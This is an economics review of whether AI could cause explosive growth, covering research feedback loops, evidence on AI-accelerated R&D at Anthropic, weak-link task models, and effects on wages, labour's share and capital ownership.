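In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu weighed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against it. The three in favour were the research loop, rapid growth in the number of digital workers, and a sudden rise in output from automating many tasks at once. For the research loop, they write the condition above for hyperbolic growth as α + λ/β > 1. They estimate λ/β at 0.32, so capital's exponent, α, must exceed 0.68. If AI can replace workers, α should be close to 1, since doubling every machine and every digital worker should roughly double output.

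They considered the research loop a relatively strong argument because the semi-endogenous model fits both the long acceleration of the past and the steadier growth since. The model also implies that long-run growth should roughly match the highest rates of population growth, around 3% a year. But they accepted that institutions might explain growth better than the number of researchers.

They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They thought none of the nine objections was decisive, but warned against confidence because the models had to predict growth far outside the range economists had observed. By their account, Davidson had estimated in 2021 that the probability was 30%, assuming sufficiently advanced AI was developed.

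The 2023 review used a single ratio for all technology. Economists have since worked out how advances in software, chips and the rest of the economy reinforce one another. AI has also begun to do a good deal of AI research, so there is now some direct evidence about the feedback loop.

### Evidence from Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines scores from many tests, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence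 interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The speed-up is still larger than some well-informed observers expected. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

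It is harder to say how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR tentatively estimates about 80%, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports an earlier acceleration in three of its four measures, apparently because companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A change of technique like this could speed up progress even if AI did none of the research.

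Tadepalli objects that METR's estimate leaves out computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips for testing their ideas. He calculates that if Anthropic did this, AI's own contribution falls below half. In his model, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up when labour and computing power rise by the same proportion, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. His argument relies on Anthropic's incentives rather than on figures for what it did. If he is right, software research at Anthropic could not speed itself up as much unless the company bought more chips.

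Researchers must have become much more than twice as productive to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Better models come from both more training computing power and better software, so if only software sped up, it must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, that requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

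These figures bear mainly on λ, which Bloom's data could not separate from β. If 12 times as much effective labour made software progress two to three times as fast, the exponent on labour is between 0.28 and 0.44. That is well below 1, partly because experiments also matter, but too high to fit the view that additional researchers barely help. The staff's own estimate may be unreliable, since people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. The figures also cover only software research at one company, so they are weak evidence about research in medicine or engineering.

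Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a more capable model may replace much more human work than the one before. In the simple equation, software twice as efficient provides only twice as many researchers. If research labour instead grows as A^m, the condition for a software explosion with fixed computing power becomes m × λ > β, where λ is the exponent on labour. Davidson thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his view of the link from labour to total research effort only slightly, because a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. He now expects AI research to be fully automated considerably sooner, but thinks an explosion after that is only moderately more likely than before.

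The remaining unknown is β. METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration, and in software such returns should appear quickly. If efficiency doubled every year at the old pace and progress is now 2.5 times as fast, software becomes four times as efficient in less than ten months. With β at 0.5 and constant research effort, that fourfold gain would halve the rate of progress. But research effort was not constant, because each new model gave researchers more help. To estimate β, economists would need to know how fast that help grew and how much software improved in response. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but the company redacted them.

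## Weak links: why growth may stay slow while most tasks are automated

A shortage of computing power for experiments can slow AI research no matter how many virtual researchers a company runs. Some economists expect a similar problem across the whole economy. They think of production as a chain of necessary tasks, in which the weak links are the tasks machines can't do. These tasks limit output even when machines do everything else almost for free.

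### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the American economist William Baumol observed that sectors with slow productivity growth absorb a rising share of spending. Suppose 100 workers either make factory goods or cut hair, and people always buy equal numbers of goods and haircuts. At first, each worker produces one unit a year, so 50 workers do each job. Then factory productivity grows by 3% a year, while barbers' productivity stays the same.

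After 70 years, a factory worker produces about eight times as many goods as before. Eleven workers are now enough for the factories, and the other 89 cut hair. Haircuts take 89% of spending, up from half. A haircut costs eight times as many factory goods as it used to, because a barber must earn as much as a factory worker. Economists call this the cost disease.

Total output grows by 1.5% a year at the start but by only 0.3% a year after 70 years, even though factories keep improving at the same rate. Output can never more than double, however productive factories become. This example has an elasticity of substitution of zero, but spending shifts in the same direction at any elasticity below one.

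### Automation as a chain of tasks

In Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Baumol's observation becomes a model of automation. Output requires a large number of tasks, with an elasticity of substitution below one between them. People do each task until somebody automates it, and machines do it from then on. If b is the share of tasks that machines do, one machine does the work of one person, and the elasticity is 0.5, then:

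Y = 1 ÷ [b²/K + (1 − b)²/L]

When people do every task, b is zero and output is L. If machines then become unlimited in number, the first term in the bracket vanishes, which leaves:

Y = L ÷ (1 − b)²

Unlimited machines on half the tasks therefore raise output only fourfold. If everyone stayed in their old tasks, output would double. It doubles again because the displaced workers move to the remaining half, doubling the number of people on each of those tasks. Unlimited machines on 90% of tasks raise output a hundredfold.

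The table shows these ceilings for other elasticities, as multiples of what the economy produced when people did everything.

| Elasticity between tasks | Machines do half the tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 18 | 316 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 2,150 | 4.6 million |

Automating the last few tasks raises the ceiling on output the most. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, automating the first half of tasks multiplies the ceiling by 4, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by 100.

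### Steady growth through a long automation

Aghion and his colleagues wanted to explain why automation had not already sped up growth. In Zeira's model, each newly automated task raises both the growth rate and capital's share of income, but neither rose much in the United States for most of the twentieth century.

Suppose machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year. They do half of all tasks after 70 years and 90% after 230. The ceiling on output has risen fourfold by the first date and a hundredfold by the second, and both work out at growth of 2% a year. In general:

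growth = share of remaining tasks automated each year ÷ (1 − elasticity)

The labour share can be stable too, because two forces offset each other. Automating a task moves income from workers to the owners of machines. But as machines become more plentiful, their output gets cheaper and takes a smaller share of spending, like the factory goods in Baumol's example. With an elasticity of 0.5, capital's share of income approaches one divided by the capital-output ratio. If capital is worth three years of output, roughly the American ratio, its share approaches a third, and workers keep the other two-thirds even when they do only 1% of the tasks.

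The steady pace of automation is an assumption. Aghion and colleagues say economists know too little to predict how fast machines will take over tasks. They also describe an alternative model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which people invent new tasks as quickly as machines take over old ones, so the automated share never rises.

### Measuring seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used a richer version of this model to estimate how much of American growth came from automation. Machines and workers both get better at their tasks, at different rates. A firm hands a task to machines at the moment when they become as cheap as workers, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the machines' pace:

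TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of workers)

The baseline consists of workers' own improvement and any general progress that helps machines and workers alike.

To separate the two terms, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when machines had taken over each task. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search the literature. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle do, then to estimate what fraction of each task machines had done in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. This means machines took over, on average, about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

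The rest is arithmetic, with an elasticity between tasks of 0.3. Labour-augmenting productivity grew by 2.3% a year. Crowding workers into fewer tasks would by itself have raised it by 1.7% ÷ 0.7, or 2.4%, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1%. But TFP grew by 1.2% a year, and capital received 35% of income on average. To make up the difference, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. The gap is at least 3 points in every sector they studied and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing. (These are minimum figures if firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, as Jones and Tonetti assume.)

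They then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Capital's share of income, which was actually 42% in 2023, would have fallen to almost nothing, and faster machines would have made little difference to output. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the gap between machines and workers would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and nearly all productivity growth would move into the baseline. The estimates have also changed between drafts. In January, Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 5 points or more and attributed essentially all productivity growth since 1950 to automation, while warning that ChatGPT was the "key 'weak link'" in their results. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus'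 Academy's summary of their February talk, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half". Nobody has a record of, for example, what fraction of American bookkeeping was done by machines in 1957, so the 87% is best read as what one plausible history of automation would imply.

### Two forecasts

To simulate future growth, Jones and Tonetti added a research sector to their model. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Ideas get harder to find at the rate estimated from Bloom's data. They ran one simulation in which all machines improve as fast as they have in private business as a whole, and another in which all machines improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing.

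| | Like private business | Like computer manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over workers | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining tasks automated per year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Result | income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend | infinite income shortly before 2060 |

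The forecasts differ because of the strength of the loop from output to research and back. Suppose output rises by 1% and research spending rises with it. Let Φ be the percentage by which the resulting ideas eventually raise output per person. Jones and Tonetti show that, approximately:

Φ = [improvement of workers + automation rate ÷ (1 − elasticity)] ÷ growth of output

With workers improving by 0.5% a year and total output growing by 3%, Φ is about 1 in the first simulation and about 2 in the second. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. In the first simulation, Φ is more precisely 0.95, which implies that growth eventually settles at 19% a year. The economy approaches that rate so slowly that growth has barely changed by 2075. If Φ were 0.90, the eventual rate would be 9%, so the data are little help in predicting growth in the distant future.

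The last tasks also determine long-run growth in each simulation. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which workers themselves improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes in both simulations. In the slower one, income follows almost the same path for 75 years in either case, so decades of slow growth would not show whether an explosion was coming.

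The 2060 date for the growth explosion needs correcting, because the fast simulation begins around 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate. If the faster growth starts later, the explosion will also come later.

Jones and Tonetti have since revised the numbers. Jones's slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), give slightly faster growth in the first simulation and 13% by 2040 in the second, now labelled "Moore's Law Everywhere". The newest version is Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (November 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) reports a calculation from that paper in which output rises by less than 1% if tasks worth 1% of GDP become ten times as productive, but falls by 68% if they become ten times less productive. These figures fit an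 elasticity of 0.2 instead of 0.3. A lower elasticity alone would slow growth, so other inputs must also have changed to make the fast forecast faster.

In the abstract of his essay, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its harms sooner, since an attacker needs to break only one link. He also thinks growth could pass 5% a year if machines take over nearly all the weak links, according to a translation of the published essay. Jones became a paid employee of Anthropic in June 2026, after the essay had gone into proof, according to the translation.

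### Weak links in research

Benjamin Jones, one of Aghion's co-authors, applied the argument to research in 2025. Bottlenecks may limit growth even when AI automates research and development, as Charles Jones and Tonetti summarise his result. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5 and machines become unlimited at tasks that account for half of research costs. Research effort then doubles if human researchers do not switch tasks. The rate of progress would double at first, then slow as ideas became harder to find.

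METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to a doubling, so we can't tell from that estimate by itself whether Anthropic is approaching such a ceiling or still speeding up.

### Small gains in the next ten years

Weak links also explain some very low estimates of AI's immediate effect. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so in Jones and Tonetti's calculation, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than 1% at 0.3. Even unlimited output from all cognitive work, which they value at a third of GDP, would add only 18% at an elasticity of 0.3.

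The gain would be only 18% if nobody changed jobs or built more capital. If the displaced half of the workforce moved into the remaining jobs and was equally good at them, the gain would be 48%. If capital then grew in proportion to output, output would reach 2.7 times its old level. The 18% gain describes the first months after such a breakthrough, while reaching 2.7 times the old level might take decades of retraining and investment.

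Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in 2024, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. His method, as Liang (2026), in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, explains, uses a result known as Hulten's theorem:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on them

Acemoglu assumed, based on earlier studies, that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to use on about 23% of those within ten years. That is 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of 14.4% on these tasks, total factor productivity rises by 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these inputs and estimated 0.7 points a year, roughly ten times as much.

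According to the formula, firms would have to use AI on about half of all tasks to raise TFP by 7% in ten years with Acemoglu's cost saving. If the saving were twice as large, a quarter would be enough. Acemoglu's figure is low mainly because he expected few profitable uses of AI, and the theorem applies equally well to large numbers.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that the evidence on cost savings comes mostly from tasks that are easy for AI, so harder tasks might bring smaller savings. In the other direction, the experiments Acemoglu used involved early chatbots, and newer systems can do much longer and harder work. His share of affected tasks now looks too low. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, estimates that current models, used as people already use them, could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity. The Harvard economist Jason Furman answered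 that weak links may limit the total, as Zhao, in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, reports. (McCrory's figure is for output per unit of labour, so it is not directly comparable with the TFP estimates.)

### Must the weak links be human?

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades. Their examples include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply on a personal blog, predicts that by about 2030, AI and robots will be better than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

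Pascual Restrepo of Yale disputes the link between human work and slow growth on different grounds. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that much of today's work may never be automated because future growth doesn't need it. People could then go on teaching kindergarten while the rest of the economy grew without them. Jones and Tonetti exclude this possibility by assumption, since they asked ChatGPT only for essential tasks and their production function makes every task indispensable. Their data therefore leave open whether running a kindergarten limits the output of steel or software.

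Even permanent weak links would leave a lot of room for growth. In Jones and Tonetti's data, people still do 19% of tasks. If that share fell to 3% and stayed there, with an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited machines doing the rest would eventually raise output per person about 18-fold, even if workers did not improve. If that rise took thirty years, growth would average 10% a year and then slow sharply.

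Bayesian Investor's further claim, that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, is only partly right. In the same post, Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and how much an energy shortage would slow growth depends on how easily other inputs can replace energy.

### How weak are the links?

The evidence for a low elasticity between tasks is indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer papers that estimate 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can replace workers more easily when they can also change which tasks they automate.

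Their other evidence is the share of value added that businesses pay for the use of computers. It rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Since computing earns a smaller share despite becoming so plentiful, it is probably a poor substitute for other inputs.

A higher elasticity would also be hard to reconcile with their history of automation. At 0.5, the baseline becomes −0.9% a year, which would mean that since 1950 workers had been getting worse at their jobs or general progress had gone backwards. This argument again relies on ChatGPT's automation rate, so it is weaker than the evidence from computers.

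Breakdowns can make weak links look more limiting than they are over longer periods. In November 2026, as Neely recounts, a new router at a single radio facility in Arkansas flooded the American aviation network with data and halted departures nationwide. Airlines couldn't replace that facility in an afternoon, but in ten years they could build a second one or reorganise air traffic so that they didn't need it. Forecasts for 2040 or 2060 need the long-run elasticity of substitution, which is probably higher than the one we see in a crisis.

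### How fast do the last tasks fall?

The pace of automation matters more than the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.3 and no other source of progress, growth equals the automation rate divided by 0.7. At the historical rate of 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, growth is 2.4%. Growth of 30% would require automating 21% of the remaining tasks every year, which would reduce the share that people do from 19% to about 2% within a decade. Companies would also have to build the machines in time.

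Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to advance rapidly but still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which corresponds in this formula to an automation rate of about 3%. They are responding to much higher forecasts from people in the AI industry, including 10–15% growth from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an economy that doubles every year in the 2030s from one of the company's researchers. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of this disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

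But many people who expect faster growth could accept the weak-links model and assume a higher automation rate. Bayesian Investor does this, pointing out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have affected them much. That is a good reason to doubt that the old rate will continue. As evidence for a much higher rate, the post cites AI's ability to complete increasingly long computer tasks, but it offers no evidence for its claim that physical work will follow the same pattern.

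Self-driving cars are a reason to doubt that. Robotic cars completed a desert race organised by the American military's research agency in 2005, but more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving. The situations the cars couldn't yet handle became rarer and harder. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) reaches a similar result in theory. In its model, machines learn from data, and if they eventually take over every task, the share left to people shrinks as a power of time. If that share halves between year 10 and year 20, the next halving takes until year 40 and the one after that until year 80. Growth can still become explosive, because the data also improve the machines on tasks they already do and the economy keeps investing in more machines.

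## Wages, labour's share and ownership when machines can do all work

If machines eventually take over every task, labour's share of income will probably fall towards zero, but wages need not fall. If output rises a hundredfold and labour's share drops from 60% to 6%, the average worker earns ten times as much. If the share drops to 0.6%, the average wage stays the same, and if it drops further, the wage falls.

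### Three paths for wages

Trammell and Korinek start from the production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. Suppose the number of workers and their technology stay the same, and output grows only because machines become better or more numerous. The marginal product of labour is then proportional to Y^(1/ε), where ε is the elasticity between capital and labour, so:

growth of wages = growth of output ÷ elasticity

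If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 2, wages grow half as fast as output. Labour's share of income shrinks, but wages still rise because machines complement workers a little. If machines and workers are perfect substitutes, the elasticity is infinite, and wages grow only if technology that makes workers themselves more productive improves.

Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as natives, wages return to their old level once investors have equipped the larger workforce. If their skills differ, natives as a group gain, though natives with the most similar skills to the newcomers may lose.

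Wages can also fall, because robots compete with workers for equipment. Suppose investors can put capital into robots, which produce A units of output each without human help, or into equipment for workers, which has an exponent of α. They will equip workers only until equipment also earns A, which gives:

wage = (1 − α) × B × (α/A)^(α/(1 − α))

With α at one third, the wage is proportional to B/√A, where B is workers' productivity. If robots become twice as efficient, investors withdraw 65% of the workers' equipment and the wage falls by 29%, even though total output rises. For wages not to fall, workers' productivity must grow at least half as fast as that of robots.

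Scarce land or natural resources can have the same effect, since more machines leave less land for each worker. If all progress goes into machines, Trammell and Korinek's condition for rising wages amounts to an elasticity smaller than the reciprocal of the fixed factor's share of income. The table shows how wages change when output rises a hundredfold.

| Elasticity between capital and labour | No fixed factor | Fixed factor earns 5% of income | Fixed factor earns 29% |
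|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 times | 8.9 times | 3.9 times |
| 5 | 2.5 times | 2.1 times | down 44% |
| Infinite | unchanged | down 22% | down 85% |

Natural resources now earn at most 5% of income, while land's exponent in England in 1860 was 29%. Labour's share falls by at least 90% in every case, so a forecast of labour's share is almost no help in predicting wages. If machines substitute poorly for resources, an economy that starts in the middle column gradually moves towards the last one.

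### When automation outruns investment

Wages also depend on how fast automation happens. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them, and the most demanding task that machines can do rises steadily. In any automated task, one unit of capital does the work of one person. Labour earns more than capital as long as:

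capital ÷ workers > automated share of tasks ÷ remaining share

With ten units of capital per worker, this holds until machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or 91%. After that, too many people compete for the remaining tasks, so some go back to work that machines can do, and a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. In one example with the same amount of capital per worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%.

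Investment raises the left side of the condition and automation raises the right side, so wages depend on which happens faster. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios with an elasticity of 0.5. They took the 20-year and 5-year timelines from the range that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave in 2023.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks a year | rise by about 2% a year without end |
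| Baseline AGI | all tasks within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | all tasks within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. In the last scenario, wages recover because, as in Allen's account of Engels' pause, people are still necessary and investment makes up the shortage of capital.

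Faster automation raises wage growth up to a point. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages grow fastest in the long run if machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and they stop growing if the rate exceeds 18%. Jones and Tonetti estimate a rate of 1.7% for the United States since 1950. But these limits assume that labour is the only scarce factor. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, because the fixed factor slows investment.

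The size of the wage collapse is much less certain than its cause. Korinek and Suh start with machines doing 61% of tasks and 4.6 units of capital per worker, values chosen to give labour 66% of income. With these values, the wage falls 64%, from 1.40 today to 0.50 after full automation.

Trammell and Korinek object that present data cannot determine the second number (Korinek co-wrote both papers). The data show what people contribute in tasks that machines can't do, but not how much capital it would take to match a person once machines can do those tasks. Korinek and Suh assume one unit, which is worth about $92,000 if capital per American worker is $424,000, as Erdil and Besiroglu calculated. If the machine cost more, the worker it could replace would earn more. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the formula, doubling one unobservable term leaves today's output and wages unchanged but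 quadruples the final wage, which would turn the 64% fall into a 43% rise.

They accept that wages would rise at first, since automating a few more tasks today works like labour-augmenting technology. Korinek and Suh also find that wages can start rising again after a collapse if machines do research, because better technology raises the output of both machines and people.

### Wages tied to computing power

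In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens in the long run if AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy production and logistics as examples. Other work, perhaps including hospitality, the arts and the courts, is supplementary. People would value it, but the economy could grow without more of it.

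Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. If only people did some bottleneck task, their limited number would hold back output while computing power grew. The price of their work would rise until it paid to use computers instead. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

Y = A × (Q + H)

When machines can do all work, workers generally earn the value of what the computing power needed to replace them could otherwise produce. If replacing an accountant for a year would use computing power that could otherwise produce $50,000 of goods, the accountant earns $50,000. The exception is people in supplementary work that hasn't been automated. They earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate that work too.

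Labour's share is H/(Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations a second for all the world's computers and 10^15 to 10^18 for a human brain. On those figures, eight billion brains have 8,000 to 8 million times the capacity of today's computers. If AI software were as efficient as the brain and computing power doubled every ten months, as the stock of Nvidia chips has recently done, computers would match the combined capacity of those brains in 11 to 19 years. Labour's share would then be half, and it would fall to about 0.02% ten years later.

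Restrepo nevertheless proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. Workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much.

This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two use different starting points. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage after full automation equals the wage before machines did any tasks, 0.50 in their calibration. In the collapse, workers lose the premium they gained from partial automation. A zone without AI could not preserve that premium by keeping today's machines, because it would have to pay their owners the higher return that capital could earn outside.

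Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly argue in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, that a gain from no automation to full automation doesn't imply a gain from where the economy is now. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job, and that scarce materials could invalidate the proof. Restrepo accepts that the zone would have to compete for such materials, but expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy.

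The path of wages also depends on whether computing power or algorithms limit automation. If AI can already do the work but computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each advance can displace many people at once. Once machines can do the last task left to a group of workers, the group's wages drop suddenly to the cost of replacing them.

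### Work that people want from people

Some customers may pay for a person to do a job even when a machine could do it. Korinek, cited in his survey with Trammell, suggests childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI as examples. Thompson and colleagues think sport is the clearest case, since spectators want to see human effort and achievement, which computing power can't supply.

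Such demand could keep labour's share above zero. If people always spend 10% of their income on services that only people can provide, labour's share falls from 60% to 10% and stops there. Wages then grow as fast as output. The average wage passes its old level once output has risen sixfold, which takes about 11 years at 18% growth.

Restrepo doubts that there are many services in which human workers would be impossible to replace at any price. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and has the skill of a team of experts. In his model, a human touch makes a worker more expensive to replace, which raises the limit on that worker's wage but doesn't remove it. Korinek and Suh note that customers may also stop insisting on people, for instance if AI judges proved much fairer than human ones or if robots became hard to tell apart from human priests.

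Thompson and colleagues reply that as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment. That helps workers only if customers still want human nurses and teachers. Sport seems safer from automation, but millions can watch the same few athletes, so it can't employ many people. Childcare could employ far more, but whether parents would keep paying for it as wages rise depends on their tastes, which growth models can't predict.

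### Piketty's claim about capital

If most income comes from machines, living standards depend mainly on who owns them. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. This concentration raises income inequality much more if capital's share of income also rises as capital accumulates, which requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one. Piketty believed it had been above one for centuries.

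If capital rises tenfold while labour stays the same, capital owners' total income falls by 80% when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, but rises more than fivefold when it is 2.

Most economists think Piketty was wrong about the past. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell, the survey's co-author, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, collects the evidence. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense only if labour is the scarcer input. If capital could already sustain growth by itself, better technology should have made growth accelerate.

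Piketty's main evidence came from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was low relative to output and so was its share of income. Heavy regulation of capital could explain this. Matthew Rognlie found in 2014 that the pattern reverses after excluding housing and correcting for depreciation and changes in prices.

Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty's claim about rising inequality would become correct under full automation, because accumulating capital would no longer lower the return on capital and raise wages. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to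 about 0.75, above the highest on record for any country, which is 0.63 for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher still, since poorer households' main asset is often a house, which gains little from automation.

Inequality would then keep growing if the rich went on saving more or earning more. If one family's wealth grows by 10% a year and another's by 8%, the ratio between their fortunes grows sixfold in a century, and the poorer family can't catch up by working. Private companies, which most small investors can't buy into, now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Piketty's own claim was more moderate. In his talk *New thoughts on capital in the twenty-first century*, as transcribed by Amara, he said that returns above the growth rate lead to high but "not infinite" concentration of wealth.

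### Would labour's share really reach zero?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that an elasticity above one makes capital's share rise but doesn't take it to 100%. Investors stop adding capital when its return no longer covers depreciation and their impatience. If that happened at some finite amount of capital, capital's share might settle at 60% or 80%. Albrecht thinks AI makes this more likely, because rapid progress makes last year's machines obsolete. With depreciation of 30% a year and impatience of 3%, each new machine would have to earn 33% a year, however many already existed.

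These models allow a return that high. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, a machine produces half its own value each year, and raising depreciation from 10% to 30% would only cut long-run growth from 18% to 8%. Albrecht's argument also assumes that technology stays fixed while capital accumulates, but machines become obsolete only because technology improves. In Trammell and Korinek's model with scarce land, steady technological progress keeps raising the return on capital, so capital grows without limit and labour's share still goes to zero.

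Albrecht is right that labour's share could remain between today's level and zero for decades. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions unstated. Trammell and Patel do say that they are only exploring what follows if AI makes growth depend on capital, and they make no claim about when that might happen.

### Countries with little capital

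For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Imported machines and methods made their many low-productivity workers far more productive. Trammell and Patel, following Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that this kind of catching up would end once machines could run without workers. If two countries then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, and one started with a tenth of the other's capital per person, its income per person would stay at about a tenth of the other's.

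Factories might still move to poor countries, because robots can work anywhere. But the profits would go to the owners, many of whom would live abroad. Natural resources would help some countries, but foreigners often own those resources, including about half of South Africa's.

### Taxes, shared ownership and steering technology

Trammell and Patel propose a progressive global tax on capital. In an economy where investment drives growth, such a tax would reduce output much more than it would today. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, a 25% tax on the net return to capital would lower annual growth from 18% to 13%. After thirty years, output would be less than a quarter of what it would have been without the tax, though still about 49 times its starting level.

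Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax. Savers insist on a certain return after tax, so they would build less capital, and wages would fall because workers would have less capital to work with. This objection is serious while capital still complements labour, but it fails under perfect substitution, when the number of machines doesn't affect wages. A capital tax would therefore harm workers more during the transition than once automation was complete.

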